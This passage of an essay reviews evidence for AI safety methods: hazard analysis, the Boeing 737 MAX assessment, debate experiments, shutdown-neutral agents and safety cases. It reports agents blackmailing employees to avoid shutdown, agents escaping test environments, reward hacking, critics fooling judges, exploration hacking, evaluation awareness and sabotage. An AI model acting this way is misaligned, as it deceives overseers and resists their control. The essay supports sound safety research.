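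There is less evidence about which method is best. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) uses case examples to compare HAZOP, STPA and two older methods for use in nuclear power plants. Such examples show how the methods' results differ, but only a comparison with later accidents would show which method predicts more of them.

The weakness extends to much of the research on safety engineering. Rae, Nicholson and Alexander (2010), in *The state of practice in system safety research evaluation*, classified two years of papers from the Institution of Engineering and Technology's System Safety conference. They found a small number of observational studies with strong evaluation and many papers that gave guidance nobody had evaluated. Most of the guidance papers lacked the information needed to evaluate them later. Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020), in *A manifesto for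 Reality-based Safety Science*, argued that safety science was stagnating because it lacked empirical progress. They wanted researchers to spend more time describing how people work and less time prescribing changes.

AI safety researchers who borrow a method from engineering therefore shouldn't assume its long history proves it works. HAZOP has better evidence behind it than most of the frameworks discussed so far, and that evidence suggests even a careful team will miss some hazards.

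### Three studies from 2026

Recent studies have put structured scenarios to work on autonomous vehicles, university policies and AI risk management. They differ greatly in who took part.

Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested AV-PsySafe, a framework that adapts STPA to find psychological harms such as stress and loss of trust. They gave it to a separate team of senior engineers from Route 25, a Portuguese autonomous driving project. The engineers had done the system's original physical safety analysis, but none had used this kind of method before.

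The team analysed a safety monitor that switches off automated driving and alerts the driver when the car goes too fast, turns the wheel too far, or turns it too abruptly. These three scenarios came from tests of a real vehicle in a restricted area, in daylight and without traffic. The engineers identified nine psychological hazards and 14 unsafe control actions. One unsafe action was that the monitor might hand control back without warning, so a device meant to prevent physical harm could frighten the driver. They proposed that the system inform the driver first.

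This is better evidence than a scenario written and analysed by the framework's authors, because the team could have failed to finish the analysis or found the results useless. But between the exercise's three cycles, Sirgabsou and colleagues reviewed the results, answered questions and improved the instructions, so the study doesn't show that a team without their help would have done as well. And because only one team took part, it can't show whether two teams would find the same hazards.

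Sirgabsou and colleagues marked all four of their research questions "validated". One asked whether the method was robust enough to support refinement, and they counted the improvements prompted by the team's difficulties as evidence that it was. A team without difficulties would also have looked like a success, so this test was harder to fail. They do say they validated the method rather than psychological outcomes. Nobody measured whether drivers felt less stress or trusted the car more when it warned them.

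*Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) tested the public policies of five universities in Western Australia against 15 scenarios. Poudyal, the only researcher, wrote the scenarios in five groups. In each group, an AI system first assisted a person, then did a task on the person's behalf, and finally acted with little supervision. One group began with help in following a lecture and ended with an AI system representing a student in an appeal. Poudyal checked every scenario against each university's documents, 133 in all, to see whether they gave somebody the authority to decide the case, criteria for the decision, and a procedure to follow.

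Of the 75 combinations, 55 had no complete answer. The policies gave a complete answer in 16 of the 25 cases where AI assisted a person, in four of the 25 where it acted on the person's behalf, and in none of the 25 where it acted largely alone. In 50 cases, the documents named a responsible role in general terms but didn't give whoever held it enough criteria or procedure to make the decision.

Poudyal screened the scenarios against eight criteria, such as plausibility and relevance to higher education, before using them. A scenario needed at least 12 out of 16 points, and all 15 scenarios scored 15 or 16. The same person wrote and screened the scenarios, so Poudyal is right to claim only that this shows "protocol conformity, not external or predictive validation".

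Poudyal also fixed the scenarios, documents and scoring rules before evaluating any cases, so they couldn't be changed to avoid a disappointing result. The study's claim is about what the documents contain, so readers can check it directly by reading them. Predicting what the universities would do in a real case is harder, because staff may have internal procedures or improvise sensibly. Poudyal had no second coder to check the scores.

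*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) used a language model in place of human participants to study the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published to help organisations manage risks from AI. Simons and Broniatowski imagined a lender using either a conventional model that scores applicants or an assistant built on a language model. They wrote three difficult cases, including one in which staff came to rely too heavily on the system. GPT-5.5 played a senior executive, a line executive, a middle manager and the system's owner. It responded five times to each combination of system, case and role, producing 120 responses, and a language model scored them.

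Every response got full marks for understanding the role and turning the framework into suitable local activities. The scorer judged that 57 would improve the organisation's ability to govern the system and only 22 would plausibly reduce risk. The 57 included all 30 of the senior executive's responses but only three of the system owner's.

Some of the gap between roles was probably built into the study, because the scorer gave credit for connecting a problem to someone with the authority to act, and an executive already has that authority. Repeating each prompt shows how consistently GPT-5.5 answers it, but not how often a real manager would ignore or hide a warning. Simons and Broniatowski say they weren't trying to predict how people would behave, and that their scoring isn't a validated measure. They suggest testing the protocol with people or organisational teams next. Until then, the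 study is a useful source of hypotheses about why organisations struggle with the NIST framework.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A hazard analysis can include the right hazard and still be wrong about what happens next. Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice in less than five months, is an example. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, examined that assessment using preliminary information from the crash investigations. Its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), focuses on how Boeing expected pilots to respond to a fault.

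The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, a surface on the tail. MCAS acted when either of two sensors indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

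Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS wrongly moved the stabiliser as far as it could, and classified this hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determined how strict the safety requirements were, and it depended on the pilots responding in time. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counteract it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately reduce the extra force on the controls and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes turning off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches.

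Boeing assessed the hazard by having pilots fly a simulator in which the stabiliser moved as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw a wheel turning in the cockpit, felt the control column become heavier, and saw the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to test the response to this movement regardless of the cause. It therefore didn't simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have set off other warnings.

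On the real flights, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS. It also activated the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a possible stall, along with alerts that the two sides of the cockpit disagreed about airspeed and altitude. The NTSB describes three flights on which this happened:

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the first accident | Countered several nose-down movements, noticed the pattern, and used the cutout switches | Landed |
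| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Countered more than 20 movements, but didn't fully counter the last few | Crashed, killing 189 people |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Apparently used the cutout switches while the nose was still too heavy; the motor later came back on and MCAS acted again | Crashed, killing 157 people |

The NTSB found that the pilots' responses differed across the three flights and that none matched Boeing's assumptions. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between the assumptions used to certify the aircraft and the experience of crews who faced "multiple alarms and alerts at the same time".

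The simulator sessions produced real observations, but they weren't a severe test of the assumption. They left out the sensor fault, so pilots had one clear problem to solve and could do well even if pilots with four competing warnings would not. This was the sort of simplification Popper warned about, because it made the defenders' case easier. A single success in service can also be misleading, since one Lion Air crew coped with the fault and landed safely, but the next crew to fly the same aircraft did not.

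The FAA's guidance had allowed manufacturers to make these assumptions without clearly telling them to consider multiple alerts. In a joint 2002 study, the FAA and industry had warned that no methods were available for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. After the crashes, the NTSB recommended that the FAA develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure.

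The MAX can't show how often hazard analysis fails, because investigators write long reports about aircraft that crash, as they also did for the British Nimrod lost in 2006, and seldom about assessments that turned out to be right. The MAX does show where to look for a weak point. In the invoice framework, the manager who approves large payments plays a similar role to the pilots, and the hypothetical scenario is likely to give her a single clear warning and plenty of time. A better test would put the forged invoice among 60 other flagged payments on a busy afternoon, while a supplier is on the phone demanding money and the payment system is reporting an unrelated error.

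Assumptions about the test environment can also fail. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that AI agents under test had reached other organisations' real systems from environments the testers had assumed were isolated. A hazard analysis that lists isolation as a safeguard therefore needs evidence that the isolation holds.

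## Experiments on proposals first defended by argument

Researchers have tested parts of two AI safety proposals that began as arguments. One has AI systems debate each other, and the other would give an agent no preference about how long it runs. Some steps in the arguments held up, but the experiments exposed problems that were hard to foresee from the arguments.

### The argument for debate

People will struggle to check the work of AI systems that know more than they do. *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed having two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, who could be a person or a weaker AI system. Each debater earns a reward for winning, so each looks for mistakes in the other's case. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so the honest debater usually wins.

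"AI safety via debate" supported its proposal with a theorem about how much computing different problems need. A judge who can only make quick checks can settle more kinds of question by hearing two ideal debaters than by hearing one ideal expert. For example, an expert who claims that White can force a win in a board game may have to show a reply to billions of sequences of moves. In a debate, the opponent picks the moves that seem most likely to refute the claim, and the judge follows that one game to its end. The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge never misreads the final position.

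*AI safety via debate* also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple program, saw only six pixels of each image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two competing programs chose the pixels, according to the summary in *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026). The competing programs could see the whole image but could reveal only real pixels, so the judge never faced false evidence.

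### Debates with human and model judges

Later experiments used language, in which debaters can lie. Several used a reading test in which judges couldn't see the full passages. Researchers usually compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer that may be wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe mixed early results in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Short debates in 2022 didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. In 2024, another team found that debates between language models helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

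When the judge can't see the source text, a debate can help just by revealing a relevant passage. The 2018 argument was that debate would also help when a person overseeing a highly capable system has all the relevant documents but still can't tell whether its answer is right. In 2024, a team led by Zachary Kenton tested debates without hidden information and found that these didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

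Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for what separates the successes from the failures. In their experiments, a model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic. The last column below shows how much the critic changed the judge's score on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

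| Debater | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance, and the third fell to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues used simpler instructions. Where debate helped, it was mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, critic and judge were about equally good, and once a critic had spoken, the judge checked less and tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as testimony. Elasky and colleagues offer this explanation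 as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs.

Further rounds of argument also made no measurable difference in these experiments. A single independent critique produced most of the benefit, although the 2018 theorem depends on a long exchange that narrows the dispute to one small point. Such an exchange might still matter in training, which the experiments didn't include.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether debate corrects people who start out wrong. They wrote true and false statements about ten subjects that most people know little about, including the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The five experiments had 507 participants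 in total.

Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after. This supports the 2018 argument, but less strongly than a 16-point gain might seem to. More than two in five people still chose the false statement after a debate, compared with the half expected from random guessing. The debate group also started with lower accuracy than the consultancy group, so it had more errors to correct.

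Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the reported p-value is 1.0, so the data give no statistical support for the claim.

Results were mixed when language models were the judges. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though the fall may be due to chance. Groups of human judges did best with weighted voting, which raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. When similar AI judges discussed a case, minorities with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than minorities with the wrong answer did. In more varied panels, minorities with the wrong answer switched more often.

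### Training the debaters

Irving and his colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Training puts much more pressure on the judge than a single debate does, because the debaters have thousands of chances to learn what wins.

Kenton and colleagues trained one Google model to play two roles in mathematics problems, a solver that answers and a critic that argues the answer is wrong. A smaller model, kept fixed during training, judged which had won. For comparison, they trained a solver without a critic on the same judge's verdicts. They kept the correct answers out of both kinds of training so that they could measure how often the judge was fooled.

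Without a critic, the judge approved more and more answers while fewer of them were correct. This is reward hacking, in which a system learns to exploit errors in whatever scores it. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 72.6 per cent without a critic, 74.7 per cent with one, and 77.3 per cent for a solver trained on the correct answers. The judge's longer reliability matters more than the small gain in accuracy, because someone who can't check the answers doesn't know when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop the training at the right moment.

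The critic also learnt to fool the judge. In early runs its criticisms grew longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long texts. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words. They think debate training will probably end with the players exploiting the judge's flaws unless someone restricts them. In a similar experiment by another team, the solver became more accurate, but the critic still won some arguments with spurious objections.

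The prediction that an opponent makes a judge harder to fool therefore held in this setting, but the hope that competition would favour the truth without further help did not. A critic of the 2018 paper could have imagined a judge who prefers long speeches, much as ARC's breakers imagine reporters who say what people want to hear. But nobody could have worked out by argument alone that a limit of 150 words would be enough for this judge, or that adding a critic would make some judges check less.

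### An agent with no preference about shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal, like the off-switch game, addresses the danger that an AI agent will resist being switched off. Thornley developed it in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) and *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025). POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the condition as having a preference between two histories only if they have the same length.

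Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. Suppose an agent collects coins and prefers a long run with two coins to a long run with one. If it were indifferent between a long run with one coin and a short run with one coin, it would prefer the long run with two coins to the short run, and would have a reason to keep itself running. An agent that satisfies POST has no such reason, because adding a second coin to the long run still leaves it with no preference between that run and any short run.

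Now suppose that somebody may switch the agent off at noon, and that it can spend a coin on making this less likely (these numbers are invented):

| | Coins if it stops at noon | Coins if it runs until evening | Chance of running until evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 2 | 5 | 50% |
| Spend a coin on blocking the switch | 1 | 4 | 90% |

An ordinary agent that wants as many coins as possible compares the averages. Leaving the switch alone yields an average of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 coins, and blocking it yields 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.7, so the agent blocks the switch. Thornley argues that an agent satisfying POST and some further conditions will ignore the last column. Such an agent compares the two options separately for noon and for evening, finds that blocking yields one coin fewer in each case, and leaves the switch alone.

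The argument assumes that the agent loses coins by resisting shutdown. If the agent can take the switch apart and sell the pieces, as in Carey's example of a switch with reusable parts, it may end up with more coins whether its run is short or long. It would then dismantle the switch for the coins, even though it doesn't care how long it runs. The proposal removes one reason to resist shutdown, but an agent may have others.

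Somebody also has to produce such an agent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in gridworlds, which are simple worlds made of squares. Their method reduces the reward when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. In a simplified version, an agent plays twice, earns 1 for doing as well as possible in each run, and loses half the second reward if it repeats the first run's length. An agent that always chooses the long run earns 1.5. If the agent can't remember its first choice, its best plan is to toss a coin before each run to choose the length. Half the time it chooses two different lengths and earns 2, and otherwise it earns 1.5, for an average of 1.75.

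Cullen and colleagues scored the agents on Neutrality, which is highest when an agent is equally likely to choose each available length, and on Usefulness, which measures how well an agent does given the length it chose. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both. The training could have failed, for instance by producing agents that chose lengths at random and then wandered without collecting anything, so the result supports one step of the proposal.

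The Usefulness score is limited because it compares each run only with others of the same length. In the coin example, an agent that chooses the short run and collects both coins gets a full score, even though five coins were available in the long run. An agent that chooses each length half the time averages 3.5 coins, compared with five for an agent that always chooses the long run. A company might consider the agent that varies its choice much less useful.

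Choosing run lengths at random is also different from refusing to give something up for a longer run. If an agent can delay shutdown without giving anything up, a neutral agent may do so half the time. A direct test of Thornley's conclusion would measure how often a trained agent gives something up to stay on when offered the chance. It would also use situations unlike those in training, because an agent that is neutral in a gridworld might not stay neutral in an office.

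For language models, the available results mostly concern shutdown resistance itself rather than proposed solutions. In one series of tests, agents built on models from all the leading developers blackmailed employees to avoid shutdown in up to 96 per cent of cases, according to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. This supports the old prediction that capable agents may resist shutdown, at least in scenarios designed to provoke it. *ShutdownMod* (2026) is designed to turn any trajectory into a shutdown evaluation, which would be a harder test than a gridworld for a language model trained by Cullen's method.

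### Scripts, records and comparisons

Papers on frameworks for AI agents often report running their scenarios. This can mean that the software followed a script, that somebody recorded its behavior in ordinary use, or that somebody compared the software with an alternative. A comparison usually provides the most evidence about effectiveness, and a script provides the least.

*HADA* belongs at the bottom of this ranking. Its prototype handles loan applications for a bank. The designers took a public set of 614 applications, added each applicant's postcode, which was strongly related to income in the area, and retrained the loan model to use it. In the script, nobody objects until a customer complains. An audit manager then examines the decision, and an ethics manager removes the postcode from the model. The designers concluded from observing five scripted scenarios and reading the logs that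 *HADA* met all six of its objectives.

The designers planted the bias and wrote the complaint that exposed it. Their result shows that the software can pass a complaint to the right role and replace the model, which is useful evidence of feasibility. It doesn't show how often the system would catch a bias they hadn't planted. They also didn't compare the system with any alternative, so an ordinary letter to the bank's complaints department might have worked just as well.

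Waites reports on software that produced unscripted output. One AI agent drafts documents, a second compares their claims with the sources, and a third judges the writing without access to the sources. Over 474 tasks, the second agent examined 733 documents and labelled 381 (52 per cent) as fabricated. In the 98 projects with complete scores, the third agent's rating rose an average of 24.9 points out of 100 between the first draft and the last.

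A checker that tossed a coin would also accept about half the documents, so the nearly even split between acceptances and rejections doesn't show real quality control, although Waites treats it as a sign of it. To learn how often the checker was right, people would have to check a sample of its verdicts. The label "rejected" can also mislead, because the checker rejects true claims if the sources don't support them. It turned down six projects in a row for describing the software in ways the documentation didn't support, even where the features existed. The ratings rose partly because of the procedure, since a draft normally goes back for revision until it scores at least 85.

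These records still show behaviour that a written scenario couldn't have provided. In one task, the drafting agent had to summarise a body of literature, but its source contained only titles, authors' names and search snippets. It invented themes at first, and the checker rejected them. By the fourth draft, it refused to invent anything and offered four alternatives, which received a rating of 85. Nobody had told it to do this. However, the system was helping to write a paper about itself at the time and had read theories about how institutions handle failure, so Waites can't say whether the separation of roles caused the refusal.

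Waites names comparisons that would help to test the design. In one, a single agent would do all the drafting and checking, which would show whether separate roles help. In another, the third agent would have access to the sources but be told not to look at them, which would show whether enforcing the separation in software works better than an instruction alone. The same tasks would also need to be run on models from other developers, and the design would need to be tested on work other than writing.

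*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) tested a system that lets a language model propose actions in a company's software, such as creating a client or sending an invoice. Code then checks the user's permissions, rejects incomplete requests, prompts the user to specify which record they mean, and holds sensitive actions until a person approves them. Sohail and Haider ran 25 scenarios with the full system, then again with the permission filter, validation and approval step bypassed. Both runs used GPT-4o-mini.

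| | Full system | Protections bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe actions carried out | 0 | 2 |
| Time per routine action | About 6 seconds | About 4.5 seconds |

Sohail and Haider wrote down their hypotheses before collecting the data, and expected the protections to make the system somewhat less convenient. With them, the system was slower but completed more tasks. When a request lacked an email address, the full system returned a message identifying the missing detail, and the model asked the user for it. Without that message, the model guessed and needed three attempts. Both unsafe actions changed the wrong client's record. The company's permission checks couldn't prevent this because the user was allowed to edit both records.

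Because the model and the tasks were the same, the comparison isolates the combined effect of the protections. It can't show what each contributed, because Sohail and Haider left turning off one protection at a time for later work. They nevertheless mark as confirmed a hypothesis about the effect of disabling individual protections. They also report that every multi-step task failed when the software approved its own actions automatically. The software may not have been built to run without pausing for approval, in which case a properly designed system with fewer protections would have done better than 17 out of 25.

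The numbers are also small. If the protections made no difference, both unsafe actions would still have occurred in the unprotected trials one time in four. Seeing no unsafe actions in 25 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11 per cent.

Sohail and Haider reply that some protections are rules enforced by code, so repeating the trials would be like checking again whether a program compiles. That is fair for a rule such as "this user may not delete clients", provided that the code has no bugs. It doesn't apply to noticing ambiguous requests, which depends partly on the model. The full system noticed the ambiguity in three cases out of four. The manual baseline is weaker still, because Sohail and Haider took the times from industry benchmarks instead of timing the company's staff. Their claim that the system is 13 times faster than a person is therefore only a rough estimate.

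### Asking a model what it would do

Describing a scenario to a language model and asking how it would act takes much less work than testing an agent in that scenario. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this a questionnaire-style assessment and argue that the answers are poor evidence of what an agent built on the same model would do.

One of their examples concerns an AI system that learns its developer will replace it tomorrow. A questionnaire states this plainly, mentions that the system could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it would. An agent working in the company would find the same news in a cheerful email about a software update, among messages about lunch and a document on fire safety. Nobody would point out the ethical question or give the agent two answers to choose from. The agent could also act in many small steps, see the result of each, and use its earlier notes.

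Experiments with agents support this argument. In one study that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite, models usually refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out when connected to tools. In another, standard safety training made a badly behaved model act well in chat tests but not when it worked as an agent. Models also give different answers when somebody rewords a question without changing its meaning, so the answers can't all be correct predictions of what the model would do in the same situation.

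Some of their other evidence is less direct. For example, they cite results in which tools and planning software helped models solve more problems, but a model can become more capable without becoming more willing to do harm. They accept that the evidence is preliminary and the question remains open. Under their argument, anyone who uses the answers as a safety test would still need to show that the answers match behaviour.

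In the invoice framework, a tester could ask the checker whether it would release a payment to an account that doesn't match the supplier's record. Almost any model will say no, because the question points out the mismatch that the checker is supposed to detect on its own. To learn what the checker does in practice, the tester would have to put a forged invoice into a batch of several hundred and watch which payments go out.

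### What experiments cannot reach

Experimenters can measure accuracy only if they know the right answers, so Kenton and colleagues used mathematics, and Elasky and colleagues used code and logic puzzles. But people would need debate most for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a long research plan is sound. Both teams treat their tasks as stand-ins for such questions. Elasky and colleagues say it is still a hypothesis that their explanation applies in fields where answers are harder to check.

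A language model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it then behaves better than it otherwise would, a dangerous model could pass as easily as a safe one, and the likelihood ratio of a pass falls towards 1. Bad behaviour in a test is usually more informative, but it can also mislead, because a model that interprets the situation as a game may do things it wouldn't do in a real one. Making the test more realistic helps with both problems, but costs more and gives the model more opportunity to do real damage.

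Researchers can't experiment on AI systems that don't exist yet, but they can look for trends among existing ones. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games, one of which was debate. For a given difference in ability, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in all four games it succeeded less often as the stronger model's ability grew. Extending such a trend to far more capable systems requires assuming that nothing important changes along the way.

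Even a successful experiment usually tests only one step of a longer argument. Elasky and colleagues note that other researchers have outlined a safety case based on debate, which requires the judge's verdicts to be a reliable training signal. Their own experiments provide evidence about that requirement in tasks with checkable answers. The safety case also requires that training settles on honest behaviour, that the models explore enough alternatives during training, and that the honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument too complicated for either side to untangle.

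## Safety cases that combine argument with evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers use one to combine different kinds of results, such as a proof about one component and a test of another. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and the car industry and healthcare have since adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for developers of the most capable AI systems, who should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

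### The parts of a safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a notation with four main elements. A claim states that something is true of the system. An argument explains why evidence or a group of smaller claims is enough to support a claim. Evidence can be a test result, a proof, a survey of experts or a written analysis of threats. A defeater is something that would undermine the evidence if it were true. Whoever writes the case should record each defeater and explain how they addressed it or why it doesn't matter.

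The company in the invoice example could start by claiming that it will lose less than £20,000 to unauthorised payments next year. It could break this into one claim for each hazard, such as forged invoices and altered supplier records. It would also need a side-claim that the list includes every important hazard. If the side-claim is false, the company could be right about every hazard on the list and still lose £20,000 or more.

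The company will also have to substitute testable claims for some similar ones it can't test. It wants to know how many forgeries the checker will miss next year, but it can only count how many the checker misses in a trial. To connect the two, it needs a side-claim that the trial forgeries resemble real ones. One defeater is that forgers will change their methods, which the company might address by repeating the trial every month with new forgeries.

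| Claim | Evidence that could support it | Defeater to record |
|---|---|---|
| The designers considered forged invoices | The forged invoice story | The story covers only forgeries with the wrong account number |
| The list of hazards is nearly complete | Lists from two independent teams, and how much they overlap | Both teams may have missed the same hazard |
| The checker misses at most 3 per cent of forgeries | A trial with forgeries written by outsiders | Forgers will change their methods |
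| The manager spots at least 90 per cent of bad payments | Observation of managers with a normal workload | Managers pay more attention when somebody is watching |

A conceptual case study can support the first claim, because the designers must have considered forged invoices to write about one. It can also show which component is supposed to respond. It can't support either of the last two claims, because its author made up what the checker and the manager did. If the company cited the case study as evidence for the 3 per cent figure, its diagram would look complete even though nobody had measured anything.

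Stories in which the framework fails are useful too, because the company can record them as defeaters. One example is the story of the forger who gets a supplier's record changed before sending an invoice. The company then has to answer that story in the safety case, and reviewers can judge whether the answer is good enough.

### The sketch based on debate

A safety case sketch is an outline of a safety case in which some or all of the evidence doesn't exist yet. Buhl and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote theirs to find out what else researchers would need before a developer could rely on debate training.

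They imagine an AI company using a system somewhat more capable than people to do its own AI research. The danger is that the system will sabotage the research, for example by faking results. One copy of the system answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, on tasks that would take people one to two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre. The sketch mainly covers this second copy and makes four claims about it:

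1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the company uses the system.
4. So few errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

For the first claim, the developer could check whether the system's progress in training levels off. But it might also level off because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep it hidden. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect this. In one, the developer keeps training one debater while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding much back. They say nobody yet knows how to reliably rule out exploration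 hacking, which they call a major gap.

The second claim is hard to establish because people can't check the system's answers directly. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare the real debate with an imaginary one that follows every possible argument and counterargument to its end. The developer has to show that the two debates would give nearly the same answers, and that the imaginary one would usually be right.

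The first of those steps fails if a debater can win with an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither side can find with the computing power available. Buhl and colleagues hoped that a new form of debate, unpublished when they wrote, would solve this. The new form works only if small changes in the debaters' probability estimates don't affect the final answer. Buhl and colleagues weren't sure how to support that condition, so they left the box for its evidence blank.

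The second step depends partly on the judges. A dishonest debater might use "tested" to mean "run once" in one part of an argument and "passed every check" in another. A judge who sees only one part wouldn't notice. Buhl and colleagues list this as a defeater and say the form of debate in their example doesn't prevent it.

For the third claim, the company keeps training the system while using it, and subjects every answer and action to debate. For the fourth, it estimates how many bad actions the system would need to succeed at sabotage, and how likely it is to take that many in one session. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions and needs 25 bad ones (these numbers are invented). If each action independently has a 1 per cent chance of being bad, the system will reach 25 in fewer than one session in 10,000. At 3 per cent, it will reach 25 in about 85 per cent of sessions. The conclusion therefore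 depends almost entirely on a rate of bad actions that nobody can yet measure. A scheming system also wouldn't take bad actions independently of one another, so a real safety case would need a more cautious calculation.

| Claim | What already exists | What somebody still has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Good play | Mathematical results for simpler games | A proof that efficient debaters can play this well, and a way to rule out exploration hacking |
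| 2. Few wrong answers | Theorems about ideal debaters, and experiments with mixed results | A proof for realistic debaters, evidence that small changes don't alter the answer, and limits on judges' systematic errors |
| 3. No drift | An argument that continued training keeps rewarding the same behaviour | Evidence that the company has set up the training properly and updates the system often enough |
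| 4. Tolerable errors | A way to calculate the risk | An error rate, and an expert analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take |

Experiments published since then, such as those in which a critic kept a judge reliable for longer during training, support only part of the second claim. The fourth claim also depends on the agent staying inside the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues list escape as a separate threat but don't work through the argument against it. After the 2026 escapes from test environments, a developer would almost certainly need to include that argument.

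Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques" and that developers need much better ones before relying on it. The sketch also applies only where a few mistakes do little damage, because knowing that the system is usually right wouldn't be enough if a single action could cause a catastrophe.

A reader still learns more from this than from a successful scenario. Someone who doubts the conclusion can find the specific claim they doubt and see what evidence there is for it. Buhl and colleagues say that writing the sketch gave them research ideas and formed the basis of the alignment part of AISI's research agenda.

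### Anthropic's invented results

Anthropic published an earlier set of sketches, *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, in 2024. ASL-4 was a level of AI capability that the company expected to define later. The sketches concern a model that might be able to sabotage its developer's work, hide its abilities during tests or undermine the people and systems overseeing it. Evidence about such a model is hard to collect because the model might interfere with the tests meant to show it is safe.

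One sketch proposes monitoring a model's internal activity for patterns associated with concepts such as deception. Its imaginary developers test this on three models deliberately made to misbehave. They report that at least some of the patterns appeared every time those models misbehaved, and that suppressing the patterns prevented the harmful behaviour.

Anthropic tells readers to assume that all the evidence in the sketch is hypothetical and reflects an optimistic view of how the experiments would turn out. It also says that none of the sketches fully addresses sabotage, and that probably none will hold up in detail as real evidence arrives. It presents them as a way to get feedback and find important research topics, not as commitments or predictions.

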